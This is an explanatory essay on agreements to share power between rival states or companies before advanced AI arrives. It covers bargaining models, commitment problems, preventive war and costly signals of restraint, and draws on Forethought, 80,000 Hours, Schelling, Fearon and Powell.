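# Agreements to share power made before advanced AI arrives, and the difficulty of enforcing them

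## What are power-sharing agreements made in advance, and what are they meant to prevent?

In the debate about advanced AI, a power-sharing agreement is a commitment to divide future power, resources or control of AI in a set way, made before any party knows who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a simple case. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) In this case, the United States and China are both developing advanced AI, and each thinks it has an even chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Without a deal, one will end up with nearly everything and the other with next to nothing. So while the outcome is still open, they agree to split future resources in fixed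 shares, say half each, and install automated systems to monitor and enforce the split.

Power-sharing agreements are made in advance because a power that has already pulled clear has little reason to hand over half of what it could take. Similarly, as Forethought notes, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only until lightning strikes the house. Whether a government would prefer the guaranteed half to the gamble depends on its attitude to risk. Whether the eventual winner would honour the deal is a harder question, because the bargain faces a commitment problem, in which one party will later have both the power and the motive to break it. The parties therefore need a credible commitment, a promise that others have good reason to believe its maker will keep when the time comes. Forethought guesses that resource-sharing deals between major powers, whether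 states or companies, are the most promising kind of early deal and also the hardest to bring about.

### How a lead in AI could concentrate power

Power is uneven today. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the career advice group 80,000 Hours. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, so even the strongest have to bargain with somebody. Runaway concentration of power would remove that need. Each gain in power would make the next one easier, until a very small number of people made all the important decisions about the future and nobody else could check them.

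An AI developer's lead can grow partly because better AI lets it get more research out of the same staff and compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems). That research produces a better system, which the developer uses in the next round of research. If AI comes to do most of the research that improves AI, progress could become very fast, in what is called an intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours accepts that rivals could start their own explosions some months later, but argues that the leader might still gain a lasting advantage if the others start far enough behind or if its own initial burst of progress is large enough.

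Rulers have always needed other people to control a country, so faster research alone would not give anyone that control. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A workforce that large restrains its leaders because its members must at least tolerate what they are doing. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall or leak orders, and workers can strike. AI systems that did these jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them would remove that restraint. 80,000 Hours points out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and worries that a small group with a large AI workforce could attempt one without any human helpers. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and content, because such citizens work and pay tax. That reason might weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue.

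The concern is serious because these advantages reinforce each other. A lead in research supplies the capable workforce, which reduces dependence on people who might object. Control over institutions then brings more money and compute for research. After a few rounds of this, a ruler has also lost most of the outsiders who could correct a mistake.

### Where power could collect

Advanced AI could give one state overwhelming power over all others, and a treaty between the United States and China could address this danger. Advanced AI could also give one company such power over its rivals and the public. To guard against that, the leading developers might sign a contract, while the race is still open, requiring the winner to pay a fixed share of its profits above a very high threshold into a public fund. Or a small group, such as a president's circle or a handful of executives, could gain such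 power inside a state or company. A legislature could guard against this with a law that bars the government's most capable AI systems from acting on certain orders unless several separate bodies consent. Government and opposition both have a reason to vote for such a law if either might lose the next election.

Because these dangers are nested, an agreement can prevent one and leave another untouched. Two superpowers could divide the future fairly while a dozen people in each capital controlled their country's half. A fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how a company might end up steering a state. In 2029, a firm named Apex AI builds AI that does AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security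 systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, its executives and those of a second AI company get their way on every major decision because their systems draft the proposals and filter the information the council receives. The scenario is not evidence that any of this is likely, but it illustrates a risk for anyone drafting an agreement, since a party with a minority of the votes can govern if it controls what the other voters know.

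### What the parties could share

Profit-sharing is the easiest arrangement to write into a contract, and accountants already know how to check profits. It compensates those who lose the race to build advanced AI, but it is also the weakest protection, because a company that pays out half its profits still decides what its AI does and can stop paying if it becomes strong enough.

Sharing access to AI goes further, because rivals who can use the leader's best models, or who hold a guaranteed part of the compute that runs them, can do their own research and build their own defences. But the owner can delay the service, weaken it or cut it off. Agreements also need to define "best" carefully. Companies already use some models that they have not released, as 80,000 Hours observes, so equal access to public products could hide very unequal access to the strongest systems.

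Sharing control over decisions means giving other parties votes, vetoes or joint command over which systems a developer trains and what those systems may do. This addresses the concentration of power most directly, because others have a say before anyone acts. But it is slow, and parties who expect to be in a hurry will resent it. A veto that protects one side from domination can also block a response to an emergency.

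The parties can also divide territory or resources, so that each runs its own domain as it likes and they do not have to govern anything together. Forethought's examples of future property include permits to capture part of the Sun's energy and titles to stars. It sees value in such a split even for people who belong to neither side, because they could compare the two systems and leave one for the other, which would be impossible under a single autocrat. The two systems could also trade. But a domain is only as safe as its owner's ability to defend it, so a division of resources that ignores military strength may not last.

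A real agreement would probably mix these, because the loser of a race needs some income and enough access or control to make sure the income keeps coming.

### What every agreement needs

Whatever the parties share, they have to agree on the terms, check whether everyone is complying, decide whether a given act is a breach, and respond if it is.

In the treaty for equal halves, "half of all future resources" is too vague to apply, since nobody holds most of those resources yet. The drafters would have to say what counts as a resource, when the division takes effect and what each side may build in the meantime. They could also make the treaty less ambitious, and Forethought suggests adding an expiry date or covering only certain kinds of resources.

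Verification means checking whether the parties are doing what they agreed to do. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on satellites and on-site inspections for this. For AI, inspectors would have to track data centres, chips and what the chips are computing, some of which is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

Suppose one side turns out to have 10% more compute than it declared. That could be cheating, a counting error, or a dispute about whether a weather service's computers count toward the total. Somebody has to judge which it is, under rules that both sides accepted beforehand. A joint commission or a neutral court could do this. For deals between private individuals, Forethought also considers an AI arbiter that both parties would choose and test in advance.

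Enforcement depends on the last step, the response. Enforcing an agreement means making a breach impossible, or ensuring that a violator loses more than it gains. The injured side might impose sanctions, withdraw access to something the violator needs, or build up its own forces to match the violator's. These responses work only while the injured side is still strong enough to carry them out, so the earlier steps must finish before the violator's lead becomes decisive. If the lead becomes decisive after six months, an inspection and appeal that together take a year will finish too late.

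### AI in late 2026, and the dispute over a decisive advantage

AI now does a substantial part of the research at the leading laboratories. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures along with OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 93 days behind the best public closed models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI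 good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed.

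People disagree about whether any state or company could turn a lead in AI into a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought assumes in its case that one side will gain such an advantage if the two make no deal. A government that is less certain may still want protection, but the less likely it thinks such an advantage is, the less it should give up for that protection.

The best outside evidence that the feedback has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent AI evaluator, had extensive access to Anthropic, a leading AI developer. It found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of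 tasks* (2026) reports the same numbers and notes that they did not come from a controlled experiment. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic's own measure also suggests acceleration. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although the measure relies partly on ratings by Claude itself.

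Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which surprised them. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model. The size of the surprise is a good reason to take the acceleration seriously. But their new forecast is not independent evidence for it, because they name METR's report as the largest single influence on that forecast. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, the forecast will have to move back too.

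How much a three-month gap matters depends on the pace of progress. If a follower retraces the leader's path exactly 93 days later, then at the historical pace the leader is ahead by 93 days' worth of progress. If both move twice as fast, the same delay amounts to 186 days of progress at the old rate. At ten times the pace, it amounts to 930 days, or about two and a half years. The leader's systems would then be much further ahead of the follower's, even though the delay is still 93 days. This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, since nobody has observed progress at ten times the old rate.

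The size of the gap is also uncertain. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November, and the figure grew to 93 only because another 29 days passed. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found that open-weight models have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Both figures compare public models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private systems, as Raschka notes, and private systems would do the research in an intelligence explosion.

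There are also reasons to expect the feedback to stall. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Some of OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. Its agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves models to users. Its researchers also complained about the agents' judgment, according to The Rundown AI. But this weakness may be shrinking, since the same researchers credited the company's coding agent with helping to produce key ideas behind its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. For the previous version, they had credited humans with the ideas they examined.

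Even a very fast leader might not remain the only one with advanced AI. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to replace human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Either theft or wide availability would make it harder for one state to keep a monopoly, though theft by a rival government would not benefit the public in either country.

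The deepest disagreement is about the last step, from superior AI to command over other people. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If building factories and testing weapons slow a military build-up in the same way, rivals will have time to see it coming and respond. Those who fear a decisive advantage can answer that AI workers would do the building and testing too, and that a cyberattack needs no factory. Much depends on whether the new technologies favour attack or defence, and on how much of a country's industry and armed forces AI can run without people.

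## Why would rivals agree to share power before they know who will win?

A government that could lose everything in a race may gain from a deal in which it gives up half the prize. In Forethought's paper on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse builds a small mathematical model to show how large the gain could be. The model covers whether both sides would want to sign, but not whether the winner would later keep its word.

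### The bargain in numbers

Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they make no deal, exactly one of them will win a decisive strategic advantage and have 10,000 units, while the loser will drop to 1. The United States wins with probability p and China with probability 1 − p, and both governments agree on the value of p.

The model also assumes that the value a government places on its resources is their base-10 logarithm, so 1 unit has a value of 0, 10 units a value of 1, 100 units a value of 2 and 10,000 units a value of 4. Every tenfold increase adds the same value, so Moorhouse treats going from 1 unit to 10 as worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A government with these preferences is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble that yields the same amount on average.

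If the United States races, it has probability p of reaching a value of 4 and otherwise gets 0, so racing is worth 4p to it on average. Racing is worth 4(1 − p) to China. Moorhouse converts these values back into resources by finding each side's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it would like exactly as much as the race. The logarithm of the American certainty equivalent must equal 4p, so the amount is 10^(4p) units. China's is 10^(4(1 − p)).

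At even odds, each country's certainty equivalent is 10^2, or 100 units. An equal split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times the minimum it would accept. Satisfying both would take only 200 of the 10,000 units, so the deal creates a surplus of 9,800. For any odds, the surplus is 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)), and it shrinks as the race becomes more one-sided.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept (units) | Least the other side would accept (units) | Surplus, as a share of the total |
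|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 84% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

In every row, there is some deal that both sides would accept, but it is not always an equal split. The leader accepts 5,000 units only if its certainty equivalent is no higher than that. The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, so 4p can be at most 3.7, which means p can be at most about 0.92. The same limit applies to China when China leads, so both sides would accept an equal split only when p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. A leader with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 91% of the total.

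The model does not determine which of the acceptable deals the two sides would choose. A large surplus gives them a reason to agree, but also a lot to quarrel over. At even odds, each side would rather take 1% of the total than race, so each could try to push the other's share down to almost nothing.

### What waiting costs

Suppose the odds are even today. Both governments expect one of them to be the 90% favourite by next year, but they don't know which. The surplus is 9,800 units now and will be about 6,016 next year, whoever pulls ahead.

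Waiting also shrinks the expected surplus when one side already leads. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning. Both governments must expect the coming year's news to leave that figure unchanged on average, since otherwise they would have adjusted it already. Suppose the news is equally likely to move the American chance to 90% or 70%. Today's surplus is 8,409 units. It would rise to 9,353 if the race tightened and fall to 6,016 if the lead grew, for an average of 7,685. The average is lower than today's surplus because the surplus falls faster and faster as one side approaches certain victory.

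The leader may still want to wait, since a bigger lead would get it better terms. Forethought answers that the side behind can offer the leader a larger share to settle early. Suppose that whenever they sign, the parties give each side its certainty equivalent (the guaranteed amount it values as much as its gamble) and divide the surplus equally. If they sign today, the United States gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211. If they wait, the United States gets either 6,989 or 5,308 and China gets the rest. A risk-averse United States would value waiting as much as a guaranteed 6,091 units, and China would value it as much as a guaranteed 3,759. So China could offer an extra 361 units today, for a split of 6,150 to 3,850, and both would be better off than if they waited.

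The fall in the surplus can overstate how much rivals lose by waiting. The surplus falls by 724 units on average, but the two sides' prospects after waiting are still worth 9,849 units in total. If they are certain to sign next year, they lose only about 151 units between them by waiting. The heavy loss comes if someone wins the race before they sign, because each side has then given up a large guaranteed share for a gamble it values far less. In the model, rivals therefore have a strong reason to sign before the race could end, but only a weak reason to sign this year if the race has many years left.

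### How cautious would the parties have to be?

A risk-neutral party values every unit equally, so it cares only about the average outcome. At even odds, racing yields each party 5,000.5 units on average, so two risk-neutral parties would each demand that much to share power, and the surplus would disappear.

Economists measure caution with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral party and 1 for a party with Moorhouse's logarithmic utility. At an index of 0.5, each side would need 2,550 units to give up an even race, and the surplus would be about half the total. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that people's index usually exceeds 1, and cite US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis that assumed 1.4. A party with an index of 1.4 would value the even race at only about 5 units, less than the 10 it already has,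 so it would prefer no race.

How badly the loser fares also matters. If losing left a country with 1,000 units instead of 1, a party with Moorhouse's preferences would demand at least 3,162 units to give up a race it had an even chance of winning. An equal split would still be better for both, but by a much smaller margin.

Ordinary people are probably cautious about power as well as money. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power. But people who compete to run a superpower or a leading AI company may be different. *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* reports that, in a survey in late 2011, members of Germany's parliament were far more willing to take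 risks than average people, and more willing even than the self-employed. The survey measured general attitudes, so it is weak evidence of how an official would gamble with a country's survival, but it does make it unsafe to assume that leaders share the public's caution.

A leader's aims could make sharing power more or less attractive. A leader who wants to spread an ideology as widely as possible may value additional resources almost as much as the first ones, and so be close to risk-neutral. One who mainly wants to stay in office already has most of what more resources could buy and could lose all of it in a defeat, which is a reason to prefer a guaranteed share.

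The two sides may not be equally cautious. If the odds are even and one side is risk-neutral while the other has Moorhouse's preferences, the risk-neutral side will demand slightly more than half, while the cautious side would settle for 100 units. They can still make a deal, but the risk-neutral side is likely to get the larger share. Each government therefore has a motive to pretend it isn't afraid of losing, which could make a deal harder to reach.

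### Can a state be risk-averse?

Certainty equivalents assume that resources come in units. O'Neill (1998) argues in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* that economists' idea of risk aversion makes sense only for goods measured on a scale where equal steps mean equal amounts, as with money. International decisions usually concern other things, such as sovereignty or security, and it is hard to say what half of a country's sovereignty would be. O'Neill concludes that many claims about risk-averse states are formally meaningless.

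The objection is weaker for agreements about things people can count. LawAI describes a proposal for a joint US–Chinese laboratory in which the two countries would split inference compute (the capacity used to run trained AI models) roughly equally. Access to the same model would be of little use to a country with 10,000 times less compute, because it could run 10,000 times fewer copies. A government can sensibly compare a guaranteed half of that compute with a gamble on all of it, though it would still have to judge how much security the compute would provide.

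A country might not protect itself enough against risk even if its citizens are cautious. Stone (2009), in *Risk in International Politics*, argues that representative governments spend too little on public goods that insure against risk. When wealth is unequal, such insurance benefits some people much more than others, and the median voter wants less of it than would be best overall. A power-sharing agreement is this kind of insurance, since the country gives up part of what it would gain by winning to protect itself against defeat. In the United States, a treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so a minority that objects to what the country would give up can block it.

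### When both sides expect to win

Moorhouse's two governments agree on the odds, but real rivals might each think they are ahead. If each believes its own chance of winning is 70%, each needs 10^2.8, or about 631 units. Together they need 1,262 of the 10,000 available, so a deal is still easily possible. If each believes its own chance is 95%, at least one must be badly mistaken, but neither will know that it is the mistaken one. Each then needs about 6,310 units, and no division can satisfy both.

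Overconfident parties can still agree here because they are assumed to be cautious. At an index of 0.5, two parties that each claim a 70% chance of winning would each need 4,942 units, so a deal would be barely possible. Two risk-neutral parties could not agree even if each put its chance at only 51%.

Both governments could reasonably be optimistic about winning. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* credits China with a strong ability to finance infrastructure, direct companies and mobilise industry, and the United States with private technical expertise, capital markets and alliances. Officials in Washington may think that better models will decide the race, while officials in Beijing may think that factories and power stations will. Each side may also overlook what the other has kept secret.

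Optimism also weakens the argument for signing early, because a government that expects the coming year's news to favour it expects better terms next year. The rivals could try to correct each other's estimates by revealing more about their unreleased systems. If the true odds are even, this would restore nearly all of the surplus. But if one side turned out to have a 99% chance of winning, only 8.8% of the surplus would remain, and that side would dictate most of the terms.

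Some disagreements make a deal easier. In a comment on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), OscarD proposes that the two powers jointly build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and let it reason about morality from both Western and Chinese texts. Each side presumably believes that its own system is right and that fair reflection would confirm this, so each would expect the arrangement to favour it and be keener to sign. But the proposal requires each government to trust its moral convictions enough to stake the future on them, and few governments have shown that kind of trust.

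### Reasons to settle that do not depend on caution

In the example so far, racing only determines who gets the resources. If racing could also destroy the resources, even risk-neutral parties could gain from a deal. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves each country with 1 unit. If the two are equally likely to win, each can expect about 4,000 units from racing. A deal that avoided the disaster would add, on average, about 2,000 units for them to share.

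War could cause such a disaster. Lawfare points out that a country falling behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack before its rival's lead becomes permanent. Loss of control over AI could also cause one. Interviewed in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls loss of control more likely than not under current race conditions. His team's Plan A would have the United States and China ban rapid intelligence explosions, publish their AI research and let other countries and companies catch up. Kokotajlo's estimate is far from settled opinion, but a much smaller risk would still create a surplus. To gain that surplus, the parties would have to slow or stop the race. A promise to divide the winnings afterwards would not be enough, although it might make each side less desperate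 to come first.

Abundance could also give rivals a reason to share power. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if cooperation gets the world safely to enormous wealth, a smaller fraction of that wealth could be worth more to a country than what it could expect from winning a contest.

These shared interests do not settle how to divide the gains. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the two governments' interests conflict over outcomes between human extinction and great benefit for all, where they care about relative gains and the distribution of power. If each cares only about its lead over the other, whatever one gains the other loses, and no split can please both. Friedman sees this difficulty in Plan A. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but they are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. An agreement that kept a decisive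 American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a share in a stronger international project. He infers this from official policy's emphasis on self-reliance and sovereignty, but that policy shows only China's stated goals in general. If he is right, offering a larger share of the joint project might not persuade them, and negotiators might do better to guarantee each side a domain that it governs alone.

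### Bargaining behind a veil of ignorance

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power after an intelligence explosion. For example, the United States and China could promise that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both might sign because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything. The two options yield the same amount on average, so only a risk-averse party would prefer the guarantee. In Moorhouse's later model, a party with a 20% chance of winning would give up the race for about 6 of the 10,000 total units, far less than the 2,000 it would get from a 20% share.

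They apply the same reasoning within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain massive power from AI, those people will do more to keep it, and this broad agreement will disappear. Bostrom and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument for the whole world. Since nobody is sure when advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, most people would, in their view, benefit from a scheme that works like insurance and redistributes some of the gains.

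The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from political philosophy. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing social arrangements without knowing what their own position in society would be. He showed that people who maximise their expected utility, the average value of what they might get, will choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls argued instead that people who know neither their social position nor their natural talents would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off person does best.

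Real rivals know far more about their positions than Harsanyi's or Rawls's parties do. American and Chinese officials know which country they represent, how strong it is today and roughly how the race is going. A country with a 90% chance of winning will ask for more than an equal share, so the bargain will partly reflect its strength. Forethought accepts that the veil is only partial, and suggests that agreements come closer to serving everyone's welfare when the parties' ignorance is more nearly equal. But a bargain between two governments may still neglect people elsewhere, because the negotiators know they won't turn out to be citizens of a third country, as Rawls's parties might.

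Some readers doubt that the parties must settle the terms before they know who will win. In the discussion below finm's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt asks whether they could agree only on general principles and trust wiser people later to apply them fairly, so that they wouldn't have to put a value on things they barely understand. But by then the winner would know which interpretation suited it, so the parties would have to choose an independent interpreter in advance. A reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* on LessWrong suggests that some kinds of agents might compensate the losers afterwards without any specific deal, because they would reason that they would have wanted the same insurance. Relying on this would be very risky for a rival, since it cannot know beforehand whether the winner will reason that way.

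Racing can also reduce rivals' uncertainty about who will win. Rawls's parties, behind their veil of ignorance, can do nothing to improve their place in society before they choose, but a government can build data centres, recruit researchers and spy on its rival while it negotiates over AI. Each of these steps may improve its odds of winning and its bargaining position. The talks themselves could speed up the race if both sides expect their share of power to depend on how strong they are when they sign.

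## Why would the winner keep the agreement?

The commitment problem can make a bargain fail even if both governments want it and are sincere when they sign, because each knows that the winner may later be strong enough to refuse to share power.

### The power to make a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but nothing would make him keep his promise once he was free, so the kidnapper can't safely let him go. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he ever talked.

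The same difficulty arises wherever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. In business, courts usually solve it. Companies benefit from having a legal right to be sued, because few people would lend to a company they couldn't take to court. Schelling sees this right as the power to make a promise. A superpower lacks that power when it promises to hand over half of its future resources, because no court could make it keep the promise.

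If states did find a way to bind themselves, they could also use it to win concessions. Schelling imagines a man who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, similarly argues that credible commitments would make agreements between advanced AI systems more stable, but also make their threats more effective. Leskelä also doubts that such systems would find it easy to trust one another, since each might be as hard to read as a human brain.

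### When does breaking an equal split pay?

Suppose the United States and China have signed the equal split in Forethought's example, and one of them later sees a chance to take all 10,000 units instead of its 5,000. If it tries and fails, it will be left with 1 unit.

The winner faces the same choice as it did before signing, but with updated odds. A cautious government with logarithmic preferences would have refused an equal split if its chance of winning had been above about 92.5%, so it will break one once q, the probability that a breach succeeds, exceeds that threshold. For a risk-neutral government, the threshold is about 50%.

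Each side agreed to share power to protect itself in case the odds turned against it. The winner no longer needs that protection, so it has a reason to stop honoring the agreement.

A penalty could change the calculation if the violator lost F units even when its breach succeeded. If the breach fails, the violator has almost nothing left to lose. With the penalty, the cautious government keeps the deal as long as q × log₁₀(10,000 − F) is at most 3.699, the logarithm of 5,000.

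| Chance that a breach succeeds | Penalty that deters a cautious government (units) | Penalty that deters a risk-neutral government (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1,667 |
| 80% | 0 | 3,750 |
| 95% | 2,172 | 4,737 |
| 99% | 4,551 | 4,950 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A government that is certain of success will keep the agreement only if the penalty for breaking it would take away everything it gained by doing so. That gain is 500 times the 10 units the government owns today. If a cautious government pledged all 10 units as a guarantee, the chance of success it would need before breaking the agreement would rise only from 92.47% to 92.48%. Even if the penalty were large enough, a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could probably refuse to pay it.

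The other side could instead try to make a breach less likely to succeed. To deter a cautious government, it needs only about an 8% chance of defeating the attempt, because failure would be so damaging. To deter a risk-neutral government, it needs about an even chance.

### How a future breach can cause a war today

The side that expects to fall behind may act before the other can break its word. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. Sometimes they misjudge each other because they hide their strength or bluff about their willingness to fight. But Fearon shows that a commitment problem can also cause war, even between states that know everything about each other's strength and motives.

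If state A will soon be much stronger than state B, A will be able to demand better terms, and it has no way to bind itself now not to do so. B therefore compares a war today, while it still has a fair chance, with the terms A could demand later. B may attack even if it never expects A to attack, because, as Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace that it will have to accept.

A can offer B concessions to avoid a fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that A can give B everything there is to divide today and promise it a generous share tomorrow, but B will not believe a promise that leaves A with less than A could then take by force. In Powell's model, bargaining breaks down when A's power grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus from bargaining, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two could secure by fighting.

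Suppose states A and B are risk-neutral and very patient, war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 50% to 100%. If B fights now, it expects half of what survives, or 0.5(1 − d). If B waits, A could win a war for certain but would gain only 1 − d, so A would settle for that share and leave B with d. B therefore does better by fighting now if 0.5(1 − d) is greater than d, which means war would destroy less than a third of the total. If A's chance were rising only from 50% to 60%, B would fight only if war would destroy less than about 9%.

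Powell's model treats war as equally destructive before and after the jump. But a decisive advantage in AI might later let A win while losing almost nothing. B could then expect to keep almost nothing by waiting, so it might prefer to fight today even if the war destroyed most of what was at stake. If A's power grows slowly, A has more time to compensate B before B loses its leverage, but an intelligence explosion would give them very little time.

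Fearon sees one way around the problem. If states can reliably transfer the sources of military power, a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, because it avoids an attack. In AI, this could mean sharing chips and models before one side gains a large lead. A promise to share income afterwards would not reduce the jump in power.

### Why repeated dealings stop helping

States keep many promises that no court enforces, because they expect to need each other again. Suppose two parties play a repeated game in which each receives 3 units a year as long as both cooperate. A party that cheats receives 5 that year, but the other then stops cooperating and both receive 1 in every later year. If a party values next year's units at a fraction δ of this year's, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is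 0.5 or more, so the parties do not have to be especially patient.

The result changes if cheating has a probability q of eliminating the other party, after which the cheater receives 5 units every year. Cooperation then requires δ(1 − q) to be at least 0.5, so a party with a δ of 0.9 will cheat once q exceeds about 44%. Once q exceeds 50%, no amount of patience is enough. Patience then makes cheating more attractive, because a patient party puts more weight on the later years of dominance.

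Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Meeting again every day doesn't protect them, because tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering each betrayal with another, works only for someone who survives the first betrayal.

Forethought suggests that rival powers could try to keep their interaction going by growing at the same pace, with each retaliating if the other grows too fast. This would work only if each could observe the other's strength and cared enough about the future, and if no single breach could be decisive. Schelling notes that a party can make a large threat more believable by dividing it into many small ones, because punishing the first minor violations shows that it means to carry out the rest. Rivals could likewise divide a transfer of resources into small steps,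 so that neither has to trust the other with much at once.

But Forethought concedes that a state might be able to build the technologies for a breakaway in secret. A known end date would also weaken the arrangement. If both sides know a deal is about to expire, each may race to be in the stronger position when they renegotiate, and the deal may collapse early. A government that expects to have a decisive advantage soon has a similar reason to stop worrying about its reputation even before that advantage arrives.

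### Can a state prove that it would show restraint?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a narrower promise. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They want to prevent a frightened adversary from starting the kind of preventive war that Fearon and Powell describe.

They identify two obstacles, the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The power shift problem is that penalties that deter a state today may do little to deter it once it is far stronger, and its behavior while others can still constrain it is a poor guide to what it will do afterwards. The type shift problem is that a state's leaders or aims may change, so even a state that is sincere today may not keep the agreement later. Power itself may change its leaders, since no official has ever held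 so much of it.

Patell and Guest calculate how much risk a rival would tolerate that a restrained state will turn aggressive. If a preventive war would do the rival harm c and domination would do it harm V, the rival will hold back only while that risk is at most c/V. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the limit is 10%, and a single election could push the risk above it.

An assurance alone would not persuade the rival, because an aggressive government would give the same one. Patell and Guest therefore examine costly signals, which they divide into four kinds according to when the state bears the burden and whether its later conduct affects that burden.

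A state sends a sunk-cost signal by spending money now that it can't recover, whatever it does later. In an ordinary crisis, this can reveal a state's resolve, because a state that is ready to fight will pay more than one that is bluffing. It can't reveal restraint, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted. Suppose a preventive war would mean a loss of 100 for either type of state, and dominance is worth 1,000 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained state would pay up to 100 to avoid the war. The aggressive state would pay up to 1,100, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate. Any amount large enough to deter the aggressive state from paying would also deter the restrained one, so the rival learns nothing from the payment.

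Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, fall due in the future whatever the state does. An aggressive state can imitate this signal just as easily, by paying the upkeep until it is ready to dominate.

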